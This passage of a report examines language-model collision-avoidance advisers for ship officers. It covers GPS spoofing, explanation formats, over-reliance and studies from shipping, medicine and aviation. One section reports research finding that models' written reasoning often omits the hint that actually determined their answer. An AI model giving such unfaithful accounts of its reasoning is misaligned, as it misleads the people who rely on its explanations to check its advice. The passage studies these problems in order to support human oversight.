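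A false speed also distorts TCPA. IMCA's *GPS jamming and spoofing* (2026), a safety notice from a marine contractors' association, describes a vessel in the Red Sea whose displayed position jumped dozens of miles and whose speed reading rose from about 12 knots to 39. If another ship had been 6 miles ahead and heading towards it at 12 knots, the true TCPA would have been 15 minutes, but software using the false speed would have calculated 7. Few officers would believe a sudden jump to 39 knots, but an error of two knots looks normal and is easier to miss.

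The remedy is to fix the ship's position without satellites. SWZ Maritime's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a ship whose ECDIS was working by dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from an earlier one and the ship's course and speed. The screen showed the ship on its planned route when it was well to the north-west. The master ordered a heading of 345 degrees to reach the fairway, and the ship ran aground for the second time. An adviser connected to this ECDIS would have had the same false position. According to The Nautical Institute's account of the same accident, which has the same title, two distances measured by radar would have shown where the ship was.

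An officer who suspects interference should ignore advice based on AIS or satellite positions until such a check has confirmed those positions. The UK Hydrographic Office (2025) recommends that crews identify high-risk areas when planning the voyage and hold regular drills. The company could use these areas to decide where officers should switch the adviser off in advance.

### Conditions that call for extra caution

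Satellite interference is one of seven conditions in which the officer should either check the advice independently or ignore it:

| Condition | What can go wrong | What the officer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility | The advice follows the rules for ships in sight of one another | Apply Rule 19, and ignore advice that treats own ship as the stand-on ship |
| Suspected satellite interference | Positions and speeds are false but plausible | Ignore advice based on them, and use radar and sight |
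| Small craft without AIS | The advice leaves them out | Search the new course by eye and radar before turning |
| Several targets | A turn away from one ship leads towards another | Try the turn on the radar against all the ships |
| Own ship standing on | Correct advice to hold course becomes wrong as the ships get closer | Decide in advance when to act if the other ship does nothing |
| Confined water | The turn leads out of the deep water | Check depth and width on a detailed chart, and consider slowing down |
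| Short TCPA | The check takes longer than the time left | Ignore the advice and act |

The radar trial can't help with small craft that the radar isn't tracking. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has investigated a collision in a wind farm off Felixstowe between a 22.4-metre crew boat and an uncrewed survey craft only 4.58 metres long, which sank. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), the investigators have considered visibility and communication between the two vessels.

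An officer on a stand-on ship has to judge whether the other ship will give way, and the other crew may not know that they should. MAIB's *Collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* (2026) found that the trawler's crew had no formal navigation training and were unaware of their responsibilities. The tanker's crew were trained and experienced but did not follow the rules either. A language model can't tell from radar or AIS whether the other crew know the rules or will follow them. It can only report that the other ship has not turned yet, which the officer can see from its bearing and distance.

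In confined water, the chart may be inadequate. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) describes a bulk carrier passing through the Sound, between Sweden and Denmark, on 31 May 2025. Its ECDIS had no detailed chart of the area, and the planned route crossed a shoal. The ship passed several buoys that were missing from the screen, but the bridge team did not notice until it was too late. The ECDIS gave an alarm as the ship approached the 10-metre depth line, and somebody acknowledged it without taking action. The ship ran aground in water 3.2 metres deep.

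Software that took its depths from this ECDIS could have recommended a turn onto the shoal or approved the ship's existing course. The buoys visible from the bridge were the best evidence that the chart was incomplete. An officer who sees a buoy that the chart doesn't show should stop relying on any advice that depends on the chart's depths.

### When the check takes longer than deciding unaided

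In a simple encounter, fully checking the advice takes longer than deciding without it. The officer has to assess the situation independently, which is most of the work of deciding, and then read the advice and compare it with the radar. The advice can save time only if it shortens the search for a safe manoeuvre.

Suppose the officer would normally try k manoeuvres on the radar, and each trial takes a time t. With the adviser, they spend a time c reading and comparing, then try the one manoeuvre it recommends. They reject a share p of the recommendations, and in those cases have to try all k manoeuvres after all. The average time is kt without the adviser and c + t + pkt with it, so the advice saves time if:

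(1 − p)kt > c + t

If a trial takes about 20 seconds, reading and comparing take about 30, and the officer rejects about one recommendation in seven, the advice saves almost no time when there are three manoeuvres to try. With five, it saves about 36 seconds on average. The assumed rejection rate is close to CORALL's error rate in the encounter with three targets.

In a head-on meeting in open water there may be only one manoeuvre to try, because Rule 14 already gives the direction of the turn. Consulting the adviser then takes about 33 seconds. At the slow speed in the 294-degree example, this delay reduces the passing distance by about 30 metres. For a ship making 15 knots and turning by the same angle, the reduction would be about 105 metres. The officer may accept this reduction in exchange for a second opinion if the other ship is still far away.

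The officer should ignore the advice when the deadline from step 6 leaves no time for a full check. A company can time its officers in a simulator to find out how long they need to check the advice and start the turn. If they needed 90 seconds, an officer in the 294-degree example who wanted to pass 0.3 miles away would have to start checking within about 42 seconds of the measurement. A model that took 15 seconds to write the advice would leave 27 seconds to spare, but one that took 58 seconds would be too late.

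## What an explanation must give the officer

Reading an explanation takes time that the officer could spend looking at the radar or out of the window. It is worth that time only if it leads the officer to something they can check, such as a wrong distance or an alternative that the model overlooked. Developers use four kinds of explanation, illustrated here with the turn to 294 degrees from the earlier sections:

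| Kind | Example | How the officer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule cited | Rule 14 applies because the ships are meeting head-on | Look at the other ship's heading |
| Factors weighed | DCPA is 0.09 miles and TCPA is 9.4 minutes | Compare both with the radar tracker |
| Alternative rejected | An equal turn to port would give a DCPA of only 0.19 miles | Try the port turn on the radar |
| Uncertainty stated | The target's course may be 5 degrees out, which could reduce the DCPA after the turn from 0.37 miles to 0.30 | Wait for the tracker to settle, if there is time |

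El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues propose a program that encodes the COLREGs as logical statements and explains its recommendations in terms people can understand. Citing a rule takes only a few words, but Rule 14 doesn't specify how far to turn, so a correct citation can't show that turning to 294 degrees is enough.

Two researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University built a navigation model that explains its decisions with numerical values for collision risk. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed seafarers scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced a decision. Such figures show which factors mattered, but not why the ship should turn rather than slow down.

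A contrastive explanation compares the advice with a named alternative. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses contrastive explanations because social science research indicates that people who ask "why?" usually mean "why this instead of that?"

Much of the research uses the broader term "transparency". In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues define it as disclosing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

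### Useful reasons and true reasons

An officer who reads that the target is to starboard can confirm this on the radar. That check is useful whether or not the model used the target's position to reach its advice. An explanation can therefore help the officer judge the advice even if it does not describe how the model reached it.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Faithfulness matters when the officer uses the reasons to predict what the model will do next. An officer who reads that the model recommended a turn because DCPA was 0.09 miles will assume it would have recommended a different action at 2 miles. If the model recommends the same turn in almost every encounter, that assumption is wrong, even though every statement in the explanation is true.

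In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how faithfully models report their reasoning by asking them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably determined its choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

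Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a related problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then whether the second was larger than the first. The models sometimes answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument for each answer.

On a bridge, the officer's question could work like a hint. "Can we go to port here?" might push the model towards port, and the model could then justify the turn by citing the passing distance, without mentioning the question. These experiments tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions unrelated to ships, so the rates may be quite different for a current adviser.

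A supplier can test whether a stated reason affected the advice by using software to change that fact, recalculate every number that depends on it, and run the model again. Suppose the explanation is that Rule 14 applies because the target is on a nearly opposite course. If the new explanation still cites Rule 14 after the software has turned the target by 60 degrees, the target's course probably didn't determine the choice of rule. The change should make a different answer correct. A turn to starboard may be right in both encounters, so getting that advice twice wouldn't show whether the target's course mattered. If only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the target's name, the advice should stay the same.

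### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparison

Conventional software is easier to explain faithfully, because its programmers know how it chooses a manoeuvre. The planner that Jose and colleagues used tries a range of courses and speeds and scores each option by adding up seven penalties, including those for collision risk, violations of the COLREGs, and departures from the planned course and speed. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

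To explain the proposal, the software compares it with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. It finds the part of the cost on which the proposal has the greatest advantage, then inserts a related fact, such as the passing distance or the rule number, into a ready-made sentence. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Part of the cost | Turn to starboard | Turn to port |
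|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 10 | 18 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 20 |
| Leaving the planned course | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 42 |

The explanation would cite the rule, because 20 points is the largest difference. It would not mention the smaller difference in collision risk, or that the port turn stays closer to the planned course. The method reports only the advantages of the proposed manoeuvre, so its reasons are faithful but one-sided. A second sentence could give the main disadvantage.

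Jose and colleagues showed this system to four experienced officers. Each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. The videos showed the routes on a map, with the explanations beside it. The simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat in calm water with no shallows.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two oncoming ships. The officers who refused there wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The planner could not account for such an agreement, so a sentence about the rule did not answer their objection.

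The officers rated the explanations useful for understanding the system but were less sure they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations made supervising the system more work. One officer paid little attention to the text in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought comparisons could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Three of the four officers would have preferred to choose the alternative themselves.

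The study had no runs without explanations and no deliberately wrong proposals, so it can't show whether comparisons help officers reject bad advice. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty.

### Naming the factors and adding a percentage

In a 2020 experiment, Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues asked students to steer a simulated ship past another while a program called Caskade recommended turning left or right. The program was right 87 percent of the time, but the students followed it only 71 percent of the time. They were less willing to follow it when it recommended turning left, across the other ship's bow, because they had learned to turn right and pass behind.

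Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, added the collision rules to Caskade and listed them in the instructions among the factors it used. For each direction, the program now added up three penalties, each between 0 and 1, for a small passing distance, a large detour and a breach of the rules. It recommended the direction with the lower total. The 72 psychology students were told before they began which factors counted, but the individual recommendations came without explanations.

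Each student handled 40 encounters online. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of them and was wrong in four. The students had eight seconds to choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and could not change speed. They followed correct advice 82 percent of the time when it was to turn right and 61 percent when it was to turn left.

Pharmer and colleagues take the second figure as evidence that naming the rules helped, comparing it with a rate of 48 percent for left turns in 2020. But elsewhere in the paper they give the 2020 rate as 63 percent, which would mean no improvement. With either rate, the comparison is weak because the two experiments used different students, and the program and the scoring changed along with the instructions.

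The paper also contradicts itself on safety. Its discussion of this experiment reports larger passing distances than in 2020, but its general discussion reports no difference.

Calibrated reliance depends mainly on whether people follow right advice more often than wrong advice. The students followed correct recommendations to turn 72 percent of the time and wrong ones 68 percent of the time, so knowing the factors did little to help them tell right advice from wrong.

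A second experiment, with 56 students, tested a confidence figure. Half the students saw a percentage beside each recommendation, and the other half saw only the recommendation. Caskade was now wrong in 8 of the 32 encounters that required a turn:

| Type of encounter | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
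| Moderate (11) | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult (12) | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

Showing students the percentage made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, how far apart the ships passed, or how much they trusted the program. Students who saw it followed wrong advice 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the others. With so few students, that gap could easily be chance. The standard errors in the paper are compatible with the percentage making students anywhere from 8 percentage points less likely to 26 points more likely to follow wrong advice.

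The figures may explain the result. They varied by only 15 points, while the program's accuracy varied by 42. A student who saw "75 percent" could not have known that such advice was always right. Even in the difficult encounters, the advice was right more often than not, so a student with no better information should still have followed it. A stated uncertainty can change an officer's decision only if it is sometimes high enough that the officer's own judgement is more likely to be right.

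The experiment also can't show that rejecting the wrong advice was safer. Students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. "Wrong" referred to the combined score for safety, efficiency and the rules, and the paper does not explain why following the wrong advice left more room.

### A tone of voice that always revealed the error

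Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, got a much clearer result with a signal of uncertainty. In their experiment, 98 students looked at 96 pictures of ships through a simulated periscope. An assistant identified each ship as a warship or a merchant ship and gave its heading. The students could accept its answer or enter their own, and learned immediately whether they were right. The analysis covers 93 of the students.

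The assistant was right half the time. It made no mistakes in clear weather, was wrong on half the hazy pictures, and was always wrong in fog. All the students knew beforehand that it worked well in clear conditions and badly in fog, but did not know the exact rates.

One group heard a monotone voice, and another heard a voice whose pitch rose and fell at random. For the third group, the pitch rose like a question on whichever item was wrong, the type of ship or its heading. The researchers measured how well the students distinguished right from wrong advice with

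d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right advice they accepted and F is the share of wrong advice they accepted. The function z converts each share to a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means that students accepted both equally often.

The groups with the monotone and random voices averaged 2.06 and 2.16. A value of 2.06 would result, for example, from accepting 85 percent of right advice and 15 percent of wrong advice. The group with the informative voice averaged 4.54, which would result from accepting about 99 percent of right advice and 1 percent of wrong advice. Giving the assistant a humanlike face instead of a camera lens made no difference.

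For comparison, the average rates in Pharmer and colleagues' experiments give a d′ of about 0.1 when students knew only the factors, 0.4 with the confidence figure and 0.6 without it. The tasks differ too much to rank the results directly, but the periscope students had two advantages. They could see from the picture when the assistant was likely to fail, and the questioning tone was never wrong, so a student could have relied on the tone without looking at the ship.

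No language model can flag all its own errors, but the experiment suggests that a warning is more useful if it identifies the doubtful item. A warning such as "The target's speed comes from AIS and differs from the radar" gives the officer something to check, unlike "confidence 72 percent."

### Do explanations expose errors or hide them?

Supporters argue that explanations let the officer see mistakes by showing the facts and assumptions behind the advice. The periscope experiment supports this for explanations that contain accurate information about the error.

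Research on situation awareness provides more general support. The term covers perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*). *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 studies of automation in various fields and finds that giving users more information about what a system was doing often improved their awareness, though some results were mixed.

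For a doctoral thesis, van de Merwe then tested 34 navigators in a controlled experiment on supervising automatic collision avoidance. The display's layers of information about the system's reasoning affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important condition for safe supervision. The navigators were supervising a ship that steered itself, so their job was different from that of an officer who reads advice and then acts on it.

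The opposing argument is that an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. Adding a paragraph about Rule 14 to *Navigation-GPT*'s text would make it look more thorough without correcting its wrong TCPA of 11.1 minutes. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on high-stakes decisions outside shipping, written explanations made the system seem both more reliable and more complex to its users.

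Officers may also become less active. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) tested labels, diagrams and simulations with students and licensed navigators in a ship simulator. Participants preferred displays that helped them anticipate what would happen. But the displays did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decisions.

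The experiments on ships used different kinds of explanation:

| Experiment | Participants | Form of explanation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 72 students | Text before the task | Little difference between following right and wrong advice |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 56 students, half with the figure | Percentage beside the advice | No significant effect |
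| Jose and colleagues | 4 officers | Ready-made sentences and map graphics | Good ratings, but more work |
| Van de Merwe | 34 navigators | Layers of information on a display | Effects on awareness and performance, none on workload |
| Madsen and colleagues | Students and licensed navigators | Labels, diagrams and simulations | Uneven effects on awareness, some passivity |
| Carter and colleagues | 93 students | Tone of voice | Much better at telling right advice from wrong |

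None of these experiments tested explanations written by a language model. *Explaining anomalies at sea* (Östman, Franke and Svenson, 2025) covers textual explanations, but for maritime surveillance, where people look for unusual ship behaviour and don't have to choose a manoeuvre.

The evidence therefore doesn't settle how a paragraph from a language model would affect an officer. The two sides may also be describing different kinds of explanation. An explanation may help the officer notice a mistake if it includes a fact to compare with the radar, but not if it only restates the advice more convincingly. The results on workload may also differ because the participants faced different demands. Four officers commented on sentences they had to read, while 34 navigators used a display designed around their task.

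People's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it works. In the first Caskade experiment, the correlation between how much students trusted the program and how often they followed it was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in behaviour (0.45 squared). A company should count how often officers follow right and wrong advice instead of asking whether they liked the explanation.

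### The same recommendation in two forms

A language model might write the recommendation to turn to 294 degrees like this:

> A vessel is approaching from almost directly ahead on a nearly opposite course, and there is a risk of collision. Under Rule 14, own ship should make an early and clearly visible turn to starboard, onto a heading of 294 degrees. The ships will then pass port to port at a safe distance. The officer should keep watching the other vessel until it is past and clear.

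The advice is clear and the rule is right. At 240 words a minute, the advice takes about 17 seconds to read. But the officer can't tell how old the measurements are, what "safe distance" means, or how long the turn will still be enough. The model could have written the same paragraph whether the TCPA was 11.1 minutes or 9.4.

Each row of the next version gives the officer something to check. The clock times, the data sources and the minimum passing distance of 0.30 nautical miles are invented, because the original record doesn't include them. The other figures follow from the record, again assuming an instant turn with no loss of speed.

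| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Turn to starboard from 269.6° to 294° by 14:34 |
| Target | 1.47 miles away, 4.6° to port of the bow, heading 87.6° at 5.2 knots |
| Source and age | Radar tracker, measured at 14:32:00; AIS agrees |
| DCPA without a turn | 0.09 miles, at 14:41 |
| DCPA after the turn | 0.37 miles if own ship turns at once, at least 0.30 if it turns by 14:34 |
| Rule | Rule 14: power-driven ships in sight of one another, headings 182° apart |
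| Alternative rejected | Equal turn to port: 0.19 miles, and contrary to Rule 14 |
| Main drawback | Own ship ends up about 500 metres to the right of its old track |
| What would change the advice | The target turns about 5° or more to port; there is too little depth to starboard |
| Not checked | Depth on the new heading; craft that the radar has not detected |

The rows contain the information the officer needs for the checking sequence in the previous section. The two DCPA values show how the turn changes the passing distance, and the officer can confirm both on the radar. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that simple comparisons of passing distances might work better than the confidence figures they tested.

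The rejected alternative should be one the officer might choose. Slowing to half speed would be a poor choice here because the ships would pass only 0.08 miles apart, but an officer considering it should be able to request that comparison.

Ordinary software should fill in the numbers and the deadline, and write "not checked" wherever information is missing. The model would supply the choice of manoeuvre, the rule and the conditions that would change the advice. Software should test those conditions by rerunning the model with the changed facts. Without that test, the listed conditions are only the model's prediction of its own behaviour, which may be wrong.

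The table takes longer to read than the paragraph, so the display should start with the advice, its deadline and the two DCPA values, and show the other rows on request. Officers in Jose and colleagues' study disagreed about when explanations should appear, which is another reason to let the officer choose. Zhang and colleagues propose adapting what the display explains, and when, to the operator's current state. That might reduce the reading, but an officer could no longer count on finding the same information in the same place.

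This format also needs testing, because a false figure in a table can look as authoritative as a true one. Half the officers could receive the paragraph and half the table for the same simulated encounters, with errors in some recommendations, such as a target on the wrong side or an outdated speed. The company could then compare how often each group followed right and wrong advice, and how long each took to decide.

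## Keeping the officer from relying too much

Reliance is a behaviour, measured by counting how often officers follow right and wrong advice, while trust is an attitude, here the belief that the adviser is usually right. Officers tend to rely more on an adviser they trust, but they may follow one they distrust because they have no time to work out anything better, or ignore one they trust because they have already decided what to do. Questionnaires measure only trust, because people answer them by reporting what they think of an adviser or how they expect to use it. To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the officer would have done without the advice, what they did after receiving it, and whether it was right.

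Over-reliance means following wrong advice or no longer checking the advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Training that warns only against over-reliance may lead officers to under-rely on the model, which then takes up their attention without preventing any mistakes.

### What seafarers think of an assistant

For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues surveyed students, graduates and professionals through the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 had spent more than six years at sea.

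The participants imagined that they were the master and the officer of the watch had called them late to an unclear situation. They looked at pictures of the ECDIS and AIS displays and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. Then they saw the pictures again with the assistant's decision added. The first scenario was a simple encounter. The second had four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. After each scenario, participants filled in an 11-item questionnaire on trust.

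Trust scores hardly differed between simple and dense traffic (p = 0.936). This gives no sign that trust changed, but it doesn't prove that trust stayed the same. Most participants had not made up their minds about the assistant. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical answer was 3 for statements in its favour and 2 for statements against it, such as that it was deceptive.

The participants also tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant. The researchers simulated the assistant and made it right every time, and the participants' own answers mostly matched the expected ones, so they could have kept their plans because these already agreed with the advice, rather than through independent judgement. The survey therefore can't show how officers would treat wrong advice. The steady trust scores are also unsurprising, since the assistant never made a mistake that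 could have reduced trust.

In written comments, one participant feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others mentioned faulty sensors, false satellite positions and yet more alarms. But participants also expected the assistant to give young officers confidence. Both may be true, because junior officers have the most to gain from good advice and are the least likely to notice bad advice. These are predictions by people who know the job, and Jirak and colleagues did not observe any of these effects.

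### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) shows in detail how a crew can go on trusting a navigation aid that has failed. On 10 June 1995 the ship, with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The officers thought they were about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

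About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark, so it kept steering by the false position and stopped correcting for wind and current. Over the next 33 hours or so, the error grew by about half a mile an hour.

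The officers checked the position by plotting it on the chart every hour, as the master had ordered, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the screen. They also relied on an alarm that was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the failure, both came from the same compass and speed readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. An independent receiver that used radio signals from land showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately.

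During the last four hours the crew had several chances to notice the error:

| Time | Evidence | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | The radar showed a target where the first buoy of the traffic lane should have been | Took it for that buoy without seeing it (it was probably a different one, about 17 miles further west) |
| From about 20:30 | Look-outs reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
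| About 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | Told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A look-out reported blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report and did nothing |
| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | |

The second officer, who was on watch from 20:00, later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy. He trusted the position on the screen and discounted the missing buoy. Someone had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned him 40 minutes before the grounding.

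The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers might have come to think a second source was unnecessary. It listed their over-reliance first among the probable causes, ahead of poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) question this focus on the officers. They point out that the board cites research showing people are bad at monitoring automation and come to trust reliable systems, then faults the officers for missing signs of trouble. The objection applies to written advice too. If good advice makes officers check less, a company can't treat their checking as a constant safeguard.

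A reassuring record can build up in about a week. An officer who gets four recommendations a watch and stands two watches a day will see 50 in that time. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that all 50 will be right. The officer may then conclude that checking is a waste of time. But by the formula used earlier for clean test records, 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent.

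A simulator study at Newcastle University, *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), suggests that the crew of the Royal Majesty was not unusual. Thirty qualified officers and 30 cadets, each with at least a year at sea, stood watch with the autopilot steering and paperwork to fill in. After twelve and a half minutes, the main gyrocompass began to drift. The ship turned to port by one degree a minute while that compass still showed the original heading. A second gyrocompass showed the true heading.

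Only 30 percent of the participants noticed the steering fault in the remaining 17.5 minutes, and half of those needed an alarm to tell them that the ship had left its track. The quickest took almost seven minutes. Other alarms sounded every five minutes to imitate a real bridge, which may have made the important one easier to ignore. Because the fault was in the steering, the study shows how officers monitor automation, not how they read advice.

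### The officer as a backup

Checking advice takes skill as well as attention, and an officer who seldom makes a decision unaided gets less practice. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, interviewed five navigators on two Norwegian ferries that cross at the press of a button, one of which also docks automatically. The navigators said their job had changed from steering the ship to monitoring the system that steers it, and one described them as "the backup if something happens."

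On the ferry with automatic docking, the navigators used automation for 50 to 70 percent of crossings. They steered by hand at least twice a shift to keep the skill, and the company added this practice to its written procedures. One navigator needed to steer a couple of times to get the feel of the ship back after a long spell of automatic crossings. On the other ferry, almost every crossing was automatic. A navigator there had not steered by hand for a year and a half, although the crew might still have to steer by hand when an ambulance needs to cross quickly.

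These are the impressions of five people, and Veitch and colleagues did not measure how well anyone steered. The ferries' systems also had no collision avoidance, so the navigators still had to decide what to do about other ships. They lost practice in handling their own ships. An officer with a written adviser, by contrast, still turns the ship but may stop working out which way to turn it. This loss is harder to notice because the officer can follow correct advice for months before needing to judge traffic alone, whereas a navigator who has forgotten how to dock will find out the next time they try.

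### Physicians who received wrong advice

Even an officer in full practice may stay too close to the first answer they read, a common tendency that psychologists call anchoring. An officer who reads "turn to starboard" before looking at the radar is likely to start by asking whether starboard is safe, and may never consider slowing down. Fluent text can make this worse, because it lacks the hesitation an officer would notice in an unsure colleague.

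Nobody appears to have published a simulator trial in which certified officers received deliberately wrong advice from a language model. The best evidence on how professionals treat such advice comes from medicine.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model looks up medical texts and shows the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. The researchers did not warn them in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong. They expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

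The physicians made fewer errors overall with CORA's help. The counts in the paper also make it possible to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician wrong before seeing it | Physician wrong after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |
| All | 736 | 215 (29%) | 128 (17%) |

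Of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician had been right in 48 and gave up the right answer in 17 of those, an over-reliance rate of 35 percent. The under-reliance rate was about the same. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician still ended up with a wrong answer in 61 of them, or 36 percent. (In the other six errors after right advice, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA shared.) Because CORA was usually right, rejecting its good advice led to more than three times as many lost right answers as following its bad advice.

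The balance could be different at sea. Compared with having no adviser, an officer who rejects good advice loses only the time spent reading it, but following bad advice may cause a collision that the officer would otherwise have avoided.

The passages that CORA displayed seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one passage supported a wrong answer, but in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad passages at random. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may also have judged its sources more favorably. But the researchers plausibly suggest that a source on the right subject looks like proof even if it doesn't establish the answer. A correct quotation from Rule 14 could convince an officer in the same way even if the ships are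 actually crossing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

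Physicians chose the wrong main diagnosis in 9.5 percent of cases with the original recommendations and 23.9 percent with the altered ones. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they raised the error rate in those cases by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. Both groups had access to the model, so the trial did not measure the error rate without it.

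These results apply only partly to a ship's bridge. Like the physicians, an officer has expert knowledge, reads a confident text and is responsible for the outcome. But the physicians worked from written descriptions, while an officer can also look at the radar and out of the window. That should make some errors easier to catch, such as advice that places a ship on the wrong side. However, unlike the physicians, an officer may be tired, alone at night or watching another ship come closer, which could make errors harder to catch.

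In the Pakistani trial, half of the altered set was wrong, so an attentive physician could have become suspicious. A good adviser on a ship would rarely be wrong, so the officer would have less reason to expect an error. Newer models have surpassed those used in both medical studies. A better model will give wrong advice less often, but these studies give no reason to think people will be better at spotting the remaining errors, and longer runs of correct advice could make them worse at it.

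Airline pilots do a job closer to the officer's. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport in three scenarios, with or without support from an AI system that was not a language model. In the third scenario, the researchers counted choosing Hanover without considering the traffic situation as over-reliance. Pilots who received recommendations were six times as likely to do this as pilots who had no AI support. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction agrees with the medical results.

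### Deciding before reading the advice

The simplest remedy for anchoring is for the officer to form a plan before reading the model's advice, as in the checking sequence described earlier. The evidence that this protects against wrong advice is weak. All the physicians in the CORA study answered before they saw the model's answer, but when the model's answer was wrong, they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers.

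Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American clinicians did better reading a model's opinion before or after making their own decision. The model was a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Clinicians who read its opinion first scored 85 percent on average, and those who decided first scored 82 percent. That difference could easily be chance, but those who read the model's opinion first scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

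This doesn't show that anchoring is harmless. The model alone scored 87 percent, so clinicians who stayed close to its answer usually stayed close to a good one. The researchers did not plant errors, and a trial with few wrong answers can't show which order protects better against them. When clinicians decided first and then saw the model's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

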